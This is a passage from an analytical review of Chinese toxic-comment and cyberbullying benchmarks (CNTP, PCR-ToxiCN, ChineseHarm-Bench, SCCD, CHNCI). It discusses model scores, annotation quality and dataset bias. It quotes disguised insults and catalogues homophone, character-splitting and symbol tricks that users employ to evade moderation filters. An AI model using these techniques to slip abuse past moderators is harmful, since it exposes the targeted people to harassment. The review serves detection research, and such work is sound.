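The CNTP study tested 12 models, ten of which also received the comments as images. Across 176,916 comparisons between an original and an altered version, accuracy on the four classes fell by 5.0 percentage points, from about 50% to 45%. The share of harmful comments that the models missed rose by 6.1 points, and the share of harmless comments that they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points.

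The models changed their answers more than the fall in accuracy suggests. They kept only 75.7% of the answers they had got right on the originals, so they lost a correct answer in about 12% of the comparisons. In about 7%, they got the disguised version right after getting the original wrong. A benchmark without matched originals would show only the net effect.

Altering the anchors lowered accuracy more (4.4 points) than altering the background (2.1), as one would expect if the anchors carry the insult. But false alarms rose almost as much when the team altered only the background (4.8 points) as when they altered only the anchors (5.1). This fits the idea that strange characters by themselves make a model more likely to flag a comment, though a model could also misread a harmless word as an insult.

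The models differed widely. The table covers the 157 comments in text form, with both anchors and background altered. The last two columns give the percentage of each model's originally correct answers that stayed correct.

| Model | Accuracy on originals (%) | Kept, split characters | Kept, symbols from other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.2 | 98.1 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 69.4 | 88.2 | 76.9 |
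| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.7 | 85.6 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.0 | 83.0 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65.0 | 71.2 | 48.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.6 | 63.3 | 62.8 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 66.2 | 51.9 | 43.3 |

Splitting characters lowered detection by an average of 17 points across the nine models tested in CNTP, but it hardly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores from early 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how such disguises affect newer models.

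Showing GPT-5.5 the comments as images raised the share it kept for foreign symbols from 66.7% to 76.1%, probably because an image shows how the symbols resemble Chinese characters. For split characters, the share fell from 83.0% to 71.2%. Warning the models about disguises, while adding that "Obfuscation itself is not a violation", raised the average share they kept by only 1.0 to 1.5 points.

None of these models matched the labels on more than 71% of the originals. The labels are themselves uncertain, since two annotators had a kappa of only 0.333 on the 980 comments before the team settled their disagreements. The originals taken from PCR-ToxiCN already contained sound-based disguises. That would make the measured effect of the added alterations harder to interpret, and it is one reason to read the benchmark mainly as a test of whether a model's answer stays the same when the spelling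 changes.

Ren and colleagues list a larger dataset for structural disguises, CangjieToxi, with 28,080 texts, about half of them offensive.

### What a readable disguise proves

CNTP's altered comments averaged 3.94 out of 5 for readability, so native speakers could mostly understand them. This score may be inflated, because the same four people also checked the toxic words in the original comments, and knowing those words makes the altered versions easier to read.

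Wang and colleagues tested readers without that help by showing two people 572 altered characters out of context and having them write down the original of each. They were right 99.1% of the time. This shows that readers can recover single characters, though the published percentages imply that only about 30 of the 572 used symbols from other scripts. A whole sentence of split characters is probably more tiring to read than a single one.

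Readability also differs from offensiveness. CNTP's annotators rated how understandable a text was, while the text's label came from the original comment. A reader could understand a disguised insult but find it sillier or milder than the plain version.

A readability check also doesn't show that people write this way. The paper says that its altered texts are widely used on Chinese platforms but gives no count. The pipeline produced roughly 2,500 texts for each of the eight kinds, so an average over CNTP gives traditional characters as much weight as homophones. On a platform where users mostly use homophones, the same models would catch less than that average suggests. Each CNTP text contains only one kind of disguise, whereas Lin and colleagues note that a single *chouxiang* sentence can combine several.

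In *NoisyHate*, Ye and Le (2023) raised the same objection to English benchmarks, arguing that alterations made by algorithms may lack some traits of those people write. They built their test set from misspellings users had posted, and these still fooled detectors. Guo and colleagues did something similar for Chinese with RedNote comments whose writers had chosen which words to hide and how.

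## PCR-ToxiCN: 500 disguised comments taken from RedNote

PCR stands for phonetic cloaking replacement, Guo and colleagues' term for hiding an insult behind words that sound like it. Their argument against generated datasets is largely about near-homophones, which they consider harder to detect than exact homophones. They define a near-homophone as a syllable that differs from the original in its consonant, vowel or tone.

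Near-homophones appear in 370 of the 500 comments and in 211 of the 250 offensive ones. These counts can't show how common each kind of disguise is on RedNote, because the researchers went looking for disguises. They also make the broader claim that near-homophones are users' main way of evading filters, citing a paper by Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert. That paper presents an algorithm that generates homophones to get posts past Weibo's censors, so it is weak evidence of what users choose.

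ToxiCloakCN also contains more near-homophones than the argument suggests. Its program ignores tone, so changing 河 (*hé*) to 贺 (*hè*) produces a near-homophone by Guo and colleagues' definition. But it can't change a consonant or a vowel, as RedNote users do. Wang and colleagues, who reused some of the RedNote comments in SinoGlyphBench, quote one that reads 哪来的傻杯 ("Where did this dumbass come from?"). The writer replaced the second character of 傻逼 (*shǎbī*, a vulgar word for "idiot") with 杯 (*bēi*, "cup"). Another comment tells someone to go home and lick their ancestors' ashes, with seven of its eleven characters swapped. For example, 祖宗 (*zǔzōng*, "ancestors") becomes 组中 (*zǔzhōng*).

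Guo and colleagues do not say how many of the 370 near-homophones differ from the original only in tone. A moderator could find those by comparing pinyin without tone marks, so that count would show how much of the dataset a simple rule could decode.

Some disguises get past any rule that works syllable by syllable. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) is a study of how people hide bad reviews from detection. The phrase in its title appears to be 报吃 (*bào chī*), in which 报 ("newspaper") merges the first two syllables of 不好吃 (*bù hǎo chī*, "not tasty") into one. The reviewer uses it to evade a filter, without insulting anyone.

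### Four kinds of substitution

Guo and colleagues sort the comments by what the writer put in place of the original word:

| Kind | Example | Offensive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 傻杯: "cup" for a vulgar syllable | 169 | 183 | 352 |
| Letter | 人见人eye: "eye" for 爱 (*ài*, "love"), said of a child whom everyone loves | 50 | 37 | 87 |
| Digit | 3子真多: 3 (*sān*) for 傻 (*shǎ*, "stupid"), so "so many threes" means "so many idiots" | 13 | 19 | 32 |
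| Mixed | 1个鸡会: the digit 1, and 鸡 ("chicken") for 机 in 机会 ("chance") | 18 | 11 | 29 |

The disguises are grouped by how they look, and the boundaries between groups are loose. The mixed example contains only one disguise, a swapped character, because writing 1 for 一 ("one") is ordinary Chinese. The letter group includes pinyin spellings, English words and fixed abbreviations such as SB, the initials of *shǎbī*.

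A more typical mixed comment compares someone to 64.5 grams of gold at a "full price of 40,000", written 全价4万 (*quán jià sì wàn*). The phrase sounds like 全家死完 (*quán jiā sǐ wán*, "the whole family is dead"). The gold makes the price sound natural, and a program that swaps characters one at a time would not add it.

### From RedNote to 500 comments

The team collected the comments by hand, looking for offensive and harmless examples of each kind. They removed duplicates, advertisements and comments that readers could not understand without the surrounding thread. Three native speakers with undergraduate degrees were trained, then independently marked each comment as offensive or not and recorded the kind of substitution. Their kappa at this stage was 0.815. They settled disagreements through discussion, and two project leads reviewed the labels. The team selected the final 500 comments, half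 of them offensive, after this review. The annotators also recorded whether each comment used exact or near-homophones, with a kappa of 0.879.

This procedure favours clear cases. A researcher has to recognise a pun to collect it, so the dataset leaves out any disguise the collectors did not recognise. Removing unclear comments also tends to raise agreement. The team do not report how many comments they labelled before the selection or how they chose among them.

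The PCR-ToxiCN team reworded longer comments to avoid copyright problems and protect users' identities, and kept only very short ones as written. They took at most one comment per user and limited excerpts to 50 characters. They do not say how many comments they reworded.

"Real" therefore means that a RedNote user posted a comment with this substitution and this intent, though the researchers may have written some of the surrounding words. This matters for jokes that depend on the whole sentence, like the one about gold, because an editor who knows the hidden meaning might make it easier to see or spoil the joke. Rewording may also have removed typing habits and slang that a detector would encounter on the platform.

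### What the models caught

Guo and colleagues tested seven models with a Chinese instruction that defined offensive language. For the five models without built-in reasoning, they added a warning that the text might contain homophones and emoji.

The last column of the table gives the scores of these five models when they were instructed to reason step by step before answering. The other two, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, always reason before they answer.

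| Model | Offensive caught (of 250) | Harmless flagged (of 250) | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 109 | 6 | 0.948 | 0.436 | 0.597 | 0.533 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 118 | 16 | 0.881 | 0.472 | 0.615 | 0.562 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 105 | 21 | 0.833 | 0.420 | 0.559 | 0.510 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 131 | 37 | 0.780 | 0.524 | 0.627 | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 147 | 38 | 0.795 | 0.588 | 0.676 | 0.616 |
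| o3-mini | 136 | 19 | 0.877 | 0.544 | 0.672 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 143 | 34 | 0.808 | 0.572 | 0.670 | – |

(The paper prints an F1 of 0.662 for Qwen2.5-72B and names o3-mini as the best model. But Qwen2.5-72B's precision and recall give 0.676, which puts it slightly ahead.)

The models rarely flagged a harmless comment, but they missed between 41% and 58% of the offensive ones. GPT-4o was the most cautious, with 6 false alarms and 141 misses. Flagging all 500 comments would give an F1 of 0.667. Only three of the seven models exceed that score, though all seven are far more accurate than flagging everything would be.

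Step-by-step reasoning lowered all five F1 scores. GPT-4o missed 16 more offensive comments and had the same number of false alarms. The two larger Qwen models also missed more offensive comments, but they flagged fewer harmless ones. Qwen2.5-72B's false alarms fell from 38 to 15.

The published example of this reasoning is the comment about the building sheltered from the wind. GPT-4o checked the sentence against the instruction's definition, reported no homophones with an offensive meaning, and classified it as an ordinary description, but did not sound it out. The three-step instruction in the CNTP study had the model restore disguised words before judging, which helped a great deal.

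Swapped characters were the hardest kind of disguise to detect. Qwen2.5-32B had an F1 of 0.528 on them and 0.832 on letters. Guo and colleagues suggest that a changed character damages the meaning of the whole sentence. Familiarity probably matters too, because a model will have seen the standard abbreviation SB used as an insult many times.

Some swapped characters have become familiar slang. According to Ma and colleagues, 辣鸡 (*làjī*, "spicy chicken") is more common on social media than 垃圾 (*lājī*, "rubbish"), the word it disguises. PCR-ToxiCN does not separate established slang from one-off inventions, although a lexicon can list only the established slang.

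Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.875 on mixed substitutions and only 0.574 on swapped characters, although Guo and colleagues describe mixed substitutions as exceptionally difficult. The scores for digits and mixed substitutions are rough because they depend on only 13 and 18 offensive comments, respectively.

### Are near-homophones harder?

The argument for the dataset implies that models will do worse on near-homophones than on exact ones, but every model in the published breakdown did better on them. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, had an F1 of 0.649 on near-homophones and 0.521 on exact ones. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small number of exact homophones. A small sample makes scores less reliable, but it doesn't explain why every model scored lower on exact homophones.

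Class balance explains more of the gap. Only 39 of the 130 comments with exact homophones are offensive (30%), compared with 211 of the 370 with near-homophones (57%). F1 tends to be lower when offensive comments are rarer, because false alarms then make up a larger share of the comments the model flags.

The published scores are precise enough to recover the counts for two of the models. Qwen2.5-32B caught similar shares of the offensive comments with exact homophones (19 of 39, or 49%) and near-homophones (112 of 211, or 53%). Qwen2.5-72B caught 41% of those with exact homophones and 62% of those with near-homophones. A pun such as "boiling stuff" may be hard to detect because the innocent reading also makes sense, but 39 comments are too few to settle this.

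A detector could exploit the same imbalance. A rule that flagged every comment with a near-homophone and passed every comment with an exact one would catch 211 offensive comments and wrongly flag 159 harmless ones. Its F1 would be 0.68, slightly higher than any model's in the table, though its accuracy would be only 60%. A detector trained on part of this dataset could learn some of this rule without understanding any of the comments.

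These results don't show how much the disguises hurt the models' performance, because the comments have no plain versions to compare them with. Some of the missed insults may be so mild or indirect that a model would have missed them in plain spelling too.

### Newer models

All seven models were released between September 2024 and March 2025. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published score for a 2026 model on PCR-ToxiCN alone.

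The closest test is Wang and colleagues' SinoGlyphBench, which includes some of these comments. Before the team altered any characters, the 12 models tested agreed with 89.4% of the "benign" labels and 51.2% of the "hostile" ones, but only 29.6% of the "abusive" ones. The "cup" comment counts as abusive because it targets no group. A model that called such a comment hostile would be marked wrong even though it recognised the harm, so the low agreement makes it look as if the models missed more insults than they did. The figure also covers comments from STATE ToxiCN and CNTP, so it cannot replace a separate score for PCR-ToxiCN.

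One example suggests that the newest models can read at least some of these disguises. When warned about disguises, GPT-5.5 correctly labelled the "cup" comment abusive even after the researchers had split two of its characters into parts. Rerunning the original test on current models would take only 500 short prompts per model.

### Does pinyin help?

Adding pinyin to a comment ought to help a model see through a disguise that works by sound. Xiao and colleagues tried this on ToxiCloakCN and reported in their preprint that it lowered every model's score on the homophone version. Guo and colleagues set out to correct that conclusion. They gave two models the original text together with its toneless pinyin, and both improved.

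The two teams report different measures, so the table converts Guo and colleagues' results to macro F1. All the instructions were in Chinese.

| Comments | Model | Characters only | Characters and pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiCloakCN, homophones | GPT-4o | 0.727 | 0.741 |
| ToxiCloakCN, homophones | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| ToxiCloakCN, homophones | Mistral-7B | 0.669 | 0.651 |
| ToxiCloakCN, homophones | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.666 | 0.638 |
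| ToxiCloakCN, undisguised | GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.763 |
| PCR-ToxiCN | GPT-4o | 0.683 | 0.717 |
| PCR-ToxiCN | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.679 | 0.707 |

Xiao and colleagues' figures contradict their text. Adding pinyin improved GPT-4o's score on homophones, even with an English instruction, where it rose from 0.709 to 0.719. Only the three smaller models declined. Both studies therefore found that pinyin helps GPT-4o with disguised comments. Their results differ for other models, but they tested different ones.

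The smaller models may have declined because Xiao and colleagues had fine-tuned them on COLD's comments, most of which contain no disguise. In such comments the pinyin only repeats what the characters already express, so the models could learn to classify them largely without it.

On PCR-ToxiCN, pinyin raised F1 for the offensive class, the usual measure, from 0.597 to 0.651 for GPT-4o and from 0.627 to 0.668 for Qwen2.5-32B. GPT-4o caught 16 more offensive comments and wrongly flagged three more harmless ones. The pinyin instruction left out the warning about homophones, so an extra hint in the wording doesn't explain the gain. With pinyin, GPT-4o still missed half of the offensive comments.

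A later benchmark, *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026), suggests why pinyin might help a large model. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and QwQ-32B, were generally better than people at writing the pinyin of 5,345 characters. When given sentences containing puns, all the models found the odd word more than 90% of the time, but they were much worse at naming the word it stood for, which people did almost perfectly.

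Models thus encode how characters sound but often fail to use that information, and pinyin in the prompt gives them the pronunciation directly. *Phun-Bench* uses only exact homophones in this test, so near-homophones may be harder.

However, pinyin lowered GPT-4o's score on ToxiCloakCN's undisguised comments by 3 points, and most comments on a platform are undisguised. PCR-ToxiCN cannot measure this drop because every comment in it contains a substitution. Pinyin may also help little with the 119 comments disguised only with letters or digits, because conversion software normally leaves those characters unchanged. Guo and colleagues do not break down the gain from pinyin by kind of substitution.

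### Harmless puns

The 250 harmless comments contain the same four kinds of substitution as the offensive ones. According to Guo and colleagues, these substitutions come mostly from wordplay or typing errors. In one comment, the writer signs off with 88 (*bābā*) for 拜拜 (*báibái*, "bye-bye"). Such comments are hard negatives, meaning harmless items that resemble offensive ones. A detector that flagged every odd spelling would be right only half the time on PCR-ToxiCN, but it could do well on CNTP, where only toxic comments are disguised.

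The models wrongly flagged between 2% and 15% of these comments. These rates are low partly because the models miss the disguises, and a model can get a harmless pun right without noticing it. "I'm not Miss Li" is inoffensive whether or not the reader knows that it means "I don't understand". Reading comments literally also leads the model to miss the insult about the sheltered building. The harmless puns will be a harder test for a detector that looks for hidden meanings.

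In their April 2026 study of *chouxiang* slang, Lin and colleagues instructed models to decode initials, sound-alikes, split characters and emoji before judging each expression, and gave several insults as examples. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged more than a third of the harmless expressions. On PCR-ToxiCN, no model wrongly flagged more than 15% of the harmless comments. The two studies used different comments, models and instructions, so the gap cannot be attributed to the decoding step alone.

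The *chouxiang* collection is only partly a record of real use. The team searched Tieba, Weibo and the video site Bilibili for examples and drew on an existing collection from one Tieba forum. They then recruited fluent users to write more, to fill gaps and keep the material up to date. These invented expressions may be good slang, but nobody posted them to get past a moderator or amuse a friend. The team does not say how many expressions came from each source.

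Unlike PCR-ToxiCN, this dataset includes a plain Chinese translation of every expression, so the team could check whether a model had understood it. DeepSeek-V3.2, the best translator, got 45% of the expressions completely right but correctly labelled 73% as toxic or harmless. Guessing would get about half the labels right, so a model can score reasonably well on the labels while misreading many of the expressions.

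People also need to know the slang. In a separate test, participants had to choose the expression that fitted a gap in a conversation. Three people who knew *chouxiang* culture averaged 95%, while two who did not averaged 64%, about the same as Alibaba's large model Qwen3-Max. They all chose from a list, which is easier than spotting a pun in a stream of comments. Guo and colleagues report their annotators' education and training, but not how well the annotators knew RedNote's slang.

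## ChineseHarm-Bench and SCCD: violation records and whole threads

The RedNote researchers could collect a disguised insult only if they recognised it, and they left out comments that made no sense without the surrounding thread. Two other datasets from 2025 each avoid one of these limits. ChineseHarm-Bench consists mostly of texts that a large platform had recorded as breaking its rules. SCCD keeps Weibo discussions whole and labels each discussion as well as each comment. A third dataset, CHNCI, groups comments by the news event that provoked them.

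### A platform's own records

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built *ChineseHarm-Bench* from violation records in the internal database of one of China's largest social platforms. They do not name the platform in the paper, but in the project's code repository (zjunlp, 2025) they thank Tencent for providing the dataset. Several of them work at Tencent, which runs the messaging services WeChat and QQ. Some of the texts may therefore be chat messages, not public comments.

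The benchmark has 6,000 texts, 1,000 in each of six categories: gambling, pornography, abuse, fraud, illicit advertisements and non-violation. Abuse covers insults, harassment and hate speech. Ren and colleagues give the dataset's class balance as about 83.3%, which counts all five kinds of violation. Abuse alone makes up 17%, so their figure is not comparable with COLD's 48%.

The team built the five violation categories as follows:

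1. They collected about 15,000 records per category, each with the label the platform had given it.
2. They removed duplicates, had a program sort each category into 100 clusters of similar texts, and drew 20 texts at random from each cluster.
3. An annotator checked the resulting 2,000 candidates and discarded any that did not fit the label or fitted several labels equally well.
4. The team drew 1,000 of the remaining texts at random.

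Because every cluster supplied the same number of candidates, rare kinds of abuse have more weight in the benchmark than they had on the platform. Three professional annotators took two categories each, and nobody labelled a text a second time. The team explain that checking an existing label is fairly easy and that their budget was limited. The annotators practised together three times on 100 texts per category, but there is no kappa for the final labels. The labels on all 1,000 abuse texts depend on one person's judgement and the platform's original decision.

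The harmless texts come instead from a Chinese version of Alpaca, a collection of about 52,000 instructions with answers that an OpenAI model wrote. The abstract describes the whole benchmark as real-world data, but no platform user wrote this sixth of it. These texts probably look nothing like a heated but acceptable argument. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of false alarms, because a detector can recognise most of the harmless texts by their tidy style.

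### Scores with and without written rules

While checking the candidates, the annotators wrote down why each text was a violation. If a text belonged in its category but matched no rule, they added a rule or widened an existing one. The gambling rules list code words, such as the names of betting sites, and the web address endings that such sites often use. The abuse category has only two rules, one for personal attacks, including those in pinyin or homophones, and one for content that stirs up hostility over gender, class, region or occupation.

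The team then asked language models to put each text in one of the six categories, with and without the rules in the prompt. The table gives macro F1 across all six categories and F1 for abuse alone.

| Model | All, no rules | All, with rules | Abuse, no rules | Abuse, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
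| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| o3-mini | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The rules raised the average macro F1 from 0.64 to 0.72, but the average for abuse stayed at 0.78. Illicit advertisements gained most, from 0.49 to 0.68, and gambling rose from 0.69 to 0.85. That makes sense, because a model can already recognize insults but may need a rule to link "28" to an online betting game. The gains would probably be smaller on new texts. The annotators wrote the rules while reading the candidates from which the team then drew the benchmark, so every test text matches a rule by design, whereas new gambling slang would not.

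GPT-4o's macro F1 of 0.78 also understates how well it spotted violations. The scores imply roughly 1,300 errors in all. Its F1 of 0.86 on the harmless class means that at most about 330 of these were harmless texts flagged as violations or violations labelled harmless. In at least about three quarters of its errors, then, GPT-4o recognized a violation but chose the wrong category.

Some categories are hard to tell apart. Under the rules, a job offer that lures people with high commission is fraud, while one that pays a small commission for simple tasks such as liking posts is an illicit advertisement. The pornography category has a rule about vulgar descriptions of women that includes words like "bitch" and "whore", so a sexist insult could reasonably be labeled pornography or abuse.

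All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models still make many mistakes on similar tests. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), by a security team at Alibaba, reports a macro F1 of 72.2 out of 100 for GPT-5.4 on public content-safety benchmarks, and 78.2 for the team's own specially trained model. Each figure summarises several benchmarks, and neither is a score for ChineseHarm-Bench.

Liu and colleagues also trained small models on texts generated by GPT-4o. Each prompt specified an imaginary author, a platform, a rule to break and, in many cases, a way to disguise the sensitive words. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.47 when given the rules but no training, and 0.77 after training on 3,000 such texts per category. The disguised examples did little to improve detection of abuse. Qwen2.5-3B's F1 on abuse was 0.79 when trained with them and 0.82 without them, and the other four small models' scores changed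 by no more than 0.01. The generated disguises may not resemble real ones closely enough, or the abuse records may contain few disguises.

### What the platform never caught

Violation records include abuse that a keyword search can miss. The COLD and ToxiCN teams chose their topics in advance and so found mostly attacks on groups. A platform records whatever it acts on, including personal insults on subjects researchers would not think to search for. The records also include texts the platform has since removed, which researchers can no longer collect from its public pages.

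But the records lack the abuse that the platform missed. Suppose users post 100 abusive messages and the platform catches 60. A benchmark built from its records can draw only on those 60. A new detector that finds 54 of them has a recall of 0.90 on the benchmark, but it may find none of the other 40, which are the messages the platform most needs help detecting. Successfully disguised messages are likely to be among those 40. Liu and colleagues accept a limit of this sort by defining their subject as content that platforms would typically detect and remove soon after publication.

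ChineseHarm-Bench doesn't explain how the platform found the violations. If a keyword filter caught most of the abuse, the records would contain many familiar swearwords. If other users reported it, there would be more veiled insults. The platform did catch at least some disguised insults. In the published example of abuse, the writer replaces "mother" with "piano", presumably because the last syllables of the two Chinese words (*mǔqīn* and *gāngqín*) differ only in tone.

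### Whole discussions from Weibo

A violation record shows the offending text without the conversation around it, whereas *SCCD* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes both. It contains 677 sessions from Weibo, each consisting of a post and the comments under it, with the time and number of likes, for a total of 38,999 comments. The team call SCCD the first open Chinese dataset for cyberbullying. Weibo sessions had been labeled before, as *Investigating Labeled Cyberbullying Incidents on the Weibo Social Network* (2024) describes 89,000 of them, annotated by hand.

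A comment that is harmless by itself can be abusive in its thread. One commenter in SCCD writes 我们东北人就爱吃桌角 ("We Northeasterners just love eating table corners"). According to the SCCD team, the writer is only pretending to be from the Northeast to mock the people there, but out of context the comment reads as someone joking about their own region. To take an invented case, "Which school does she teach at?" is an ordinary question, but under a post where hundreds of people are insulting a teacher, it invites them to track her down.

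Context can also make a comment seem milder. *ModelCitizens* (2025) added conversational context to posts about various social groups and collected new ratings. With context, raters rated more posts about Muslims, women and black people as toxic, but fewer posts about the other groups.

Bullying also involves repetition, which a single comment cannot show. SCCD therefore labels a session as bullying only if it contains enough bullying comments, and then rates its severity as low, medium or high.

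SCCD draws its sessions from keyword searches on gender, region, race and LGBTQ people, discussions of notorious bullying cases from the previous three years, and everyday popular events, which by the paper's estimate supplied over 40% of the data. Preprocessing deleted emoji and converted traditional characters to simplified ones, which erased two of the disguises that CNTP tests. Some comments were already missing because users or Weibo had removed them.

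### A language model labels, people check

Five people labelled the sessions, but ByteDance's language model Doubao-pro labelled most of the comments. For each session, the annotators first wrote labels and explanations for about 10% of the comments, choosing difficult ones, and gave them to the model as examples. The model then labelled a batch of comments, starting with the most liked, and people corrected its mistakes. Once the model got 90% of a batch right, it labelled the rest of the session alone. The COLD team used the same threshold with a much weaker classifier.

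As a final check, people reviewed another 10% of each session's comments and relabelled the whole session if fewer than 90% were right. Only 9% of sessions failed. Sessions average 58 comments, so reviewers typically checked about six, and a single error would fail a session of that size. By this measure the labels are good, although reviewers who see an existing label may be inclined to accept it. The team acknowledge that errors remain in the unchecked comments.

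The comments also have labels for target and style:

| Comment | SCCD's label |
|---|---|
| "When Henan people see a manhole cover, they just can't resist stopping." | Bullying: implicit, sarcastic, against a region |
| "Shut up, you loser!" | Bullying: explicit, against an individual |
| "Damn, we lost." | Not bullying |

In ToxiCN, swearing about a lost match counts as toxic. ToxiCN and COLD mostly contain attacks on groups, but 60% of the bullying comments in SCCD target an individual.

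SCCD labels 354 sessions (52.3%) and 9,805 comments (25.1%) as bullying. In bullying sessions, 39% of comments are bullying, compared with 2.8% in other sessions. Annotators could see the comment labels when they judged a session, so Doubao's decisions about comments also influenced the session labels that people assigned. Severity depended on more than the number of bullying comments, since low- and medium-severity sessions both average about 21.

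The 25.1% depends at least as much on which sessions Yang and colleagues chose as on real conditions on social media, which they think it reflects. With fewer notorious cases in the collection, the share would have been closer to 2.8%.

### What context does to the scores

The team first tested detectors on single comments without the post or thread. Baidu's commercial filter caught 21.9% of the bullying comments, almost the same as its recall on COLD. COLDetector caught 39.0%, compared with 85% on COLD's own test set, probably in part because it was trained mainly on attacks on groups. RoBERTa did best after training on SCCD, with 65.9% recall and 73.5% precision. Its accuracy was 85.8%, compared with about 75% for a program that never flagged anything.

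The team suspect that RoBERTa missed a third of the bullying comments because it lacked their context, but they did not test this by giving it the post as well. Results on question-and-reply pairs in CDial-Bias support the idea, as does *Context Matters* (2025), which reports substantial gains on Twitter replies when classifiers also used the post that each reply answered.

SCCD tested whether GPT-4o could recognise a bullying session from the post alone, the post with random comments, or the post with its five most-liked comments.

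| GPT-4o received | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 90.4 | 64.5 | 77.9 |
| Post and random comments | 92.0 | 78.6 | 85.3 |
| Post and most-liked comments | 91.4 | 89.0 | 90.0 |

(The paper gives the last column as micro F1, which equals accuracy when every item gets one label.)

Adding five popular comments raised recall by 24.5 points without lowering precision. This large gain is expected, since most of the bullying happens in the comments. The result shows that a model can judge a discussion from a small sample, but not how much a thread helps it interpret one ambiguous remark.

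More surprisingly, GPT-4o found nearly two thirds of the bullying sessions from the post alone, without any comments, and about 90% of the sessions it flagged were bullying. Some posts may be abusive themselves, but others only concern a subject that attracts abuse. One high-severity session, for example, begins with a news item in which an Indian politician discusses his country's distrust of China. Because the team searched for several such subjects by keyword, a detector can score well on SCCD by learning which topics attract abuse. Such a detector may be useful for predicting bullying, but it could also flag a calm discussion of India.

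The test is also weak evidence about long threads, because GPT-4o saw at most a handful of comments. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) describes this as a general gap, because researchers have tested language models on harmful content almost entirely one sentence at a time. Most session datasets are also small and cover only one platform or language, according to the survey *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026). SCCD's test set has only about 200 sessions, so if GPT-4o's scores come from that set, the gap between random and most-liked comments is roughly 11 sessions.

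### CHNCI: comments grouped by incident

CHNCI is much larger and covers four platforms: Weibo, Xiaohongshu, and the video sites Douyin and Bilibili. Zhu, Zou and Wu (2025) argue in *Chinese Cyberbullying Detection* that thousands of offensive comments aimed at the same person within a short time can be devastating, even though one such comment may do little harm. They therefore picked events from the platforms' trending lists and collected the comments about each one.

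The abstract reports 220,676 comments in 91 incidents, but the paper's tables and conclusion describe a larger version with 415,463 comments in 195 incidents, 86 of which involve bullying. In the larger version, 19.2% of the comments are bullying, with an average of 25.8% in bullying incidents and 8.9% in the others.

Zhu and colleagues used three methods to propose labels, all based on the language model Llama 3:

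- **Explanation.** The model explains the comment and predicts whether it is bullying, after seeing five examples.
- **Step-by-step reasoning.** The model considers the wording, the target and the likely effect in turn before it decides.
- **Voting.** The model answers five differently worded instructions, three times each, and the majority decides.

The team combined the three results into a pseudo-label. Annotators then saw each comment with the generated explanations and chose "cyberbullying" or "non-cyberbullying". They were meant to judge every comment, whereas in the COLD procedure people checked samples of the classifier's labels. The explanations can supply background that a tired annotator might miss. The team gives the example of a jibe about the occupation of France that calls the Louvre a famous German landmark of 1941.

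In a trial, one annotator judged about 360 comments an hour with the explanations and 120 without them. At those rates, labeling the whole dataset would take each person roughly 1,150 hours with explanations and 3,500 without. But annotators may have been faster partly because they accepted the machine's reasoning without much thought. To catch careless work, the team hid 1,000 comments with agreed labels among the rest. This guards against random clicking, but less well against a persuasive wrong explanation. A better test would have had two groups label the same comments, one with explanations and one without, and compared their labels.

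Fleiss' kappa was 0.609. With bullying at 19%, two annotators agreed on about 88 comments in 100 on average, though one pair had a kappa of only 0.436. The team required all three annotators to agree on each label, yet the kappa implies that they disagreed on about 18 comments in 100. How the team settled those is unclear. In a later check of 300 random comments, another reader agreed with 281 of the labels. The other 19 are a large number compared with the roughly 58 bullying comments that a sample of that size would contain.

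The pseudo-labels also make the scores harder to interpret. The team report that methods that generate explanations beat those that do not, and that combining all three works best. But they scored the methods against labels that annotators had chosen while reading explanations from the same three methods, so any error the annotators accepted from Llama 3 would count as a correct answer.

The other detectors are less exposed to this problem, but few did well. BERT reached 70.1% accuracy after training on 1,600 comments, and DeepSeek-V3 reached 81.5% with five examples in its prompt. A program that never flagged anything would be 80.8% accurate on the full dataset. DeepSeek-V3's F1 of 79.8 cannot be its F1 for bullying comments if the test comments have the same class balance as the full dataset. With 19.2 bullying comments in every 100 and 18.5 errors, that F1 could be at most about 67. The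 published F1 scores are probably averages weighted towards the harmless majority.

Zhu and colleagues also used the timestamps to forecast how many offensive comments an event would attract in the next hour, based on the previous five hours. The best model was off by 1.2 comments on average. They did not compare it with repeating the last hour's count, so it is hard to tell whether the forecast is good.

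## One detector tested on four platforms

COLDetector's recall on SCCD was less than half its recall on COLD, although both datasets draw on Weibo. In *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (June 2026), Ren, Zhao and Wang of Beijing Jiaotong University measured this kind of loss by training a detector on COLD and testing it on comments from four platforms. They then tried to reduce the loss with a few hundred new examples.

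### From COLD to four new test sets

The detector is a Chinese RoBERTa model, and its F1 for the offensive class on COLD's test set was 0.792. (The paper prints a precision of 0.782 and an accuracy of 0.842, but its confusion matrix gives 0.718 and 0.817. The printed F1 fits the matrix.)

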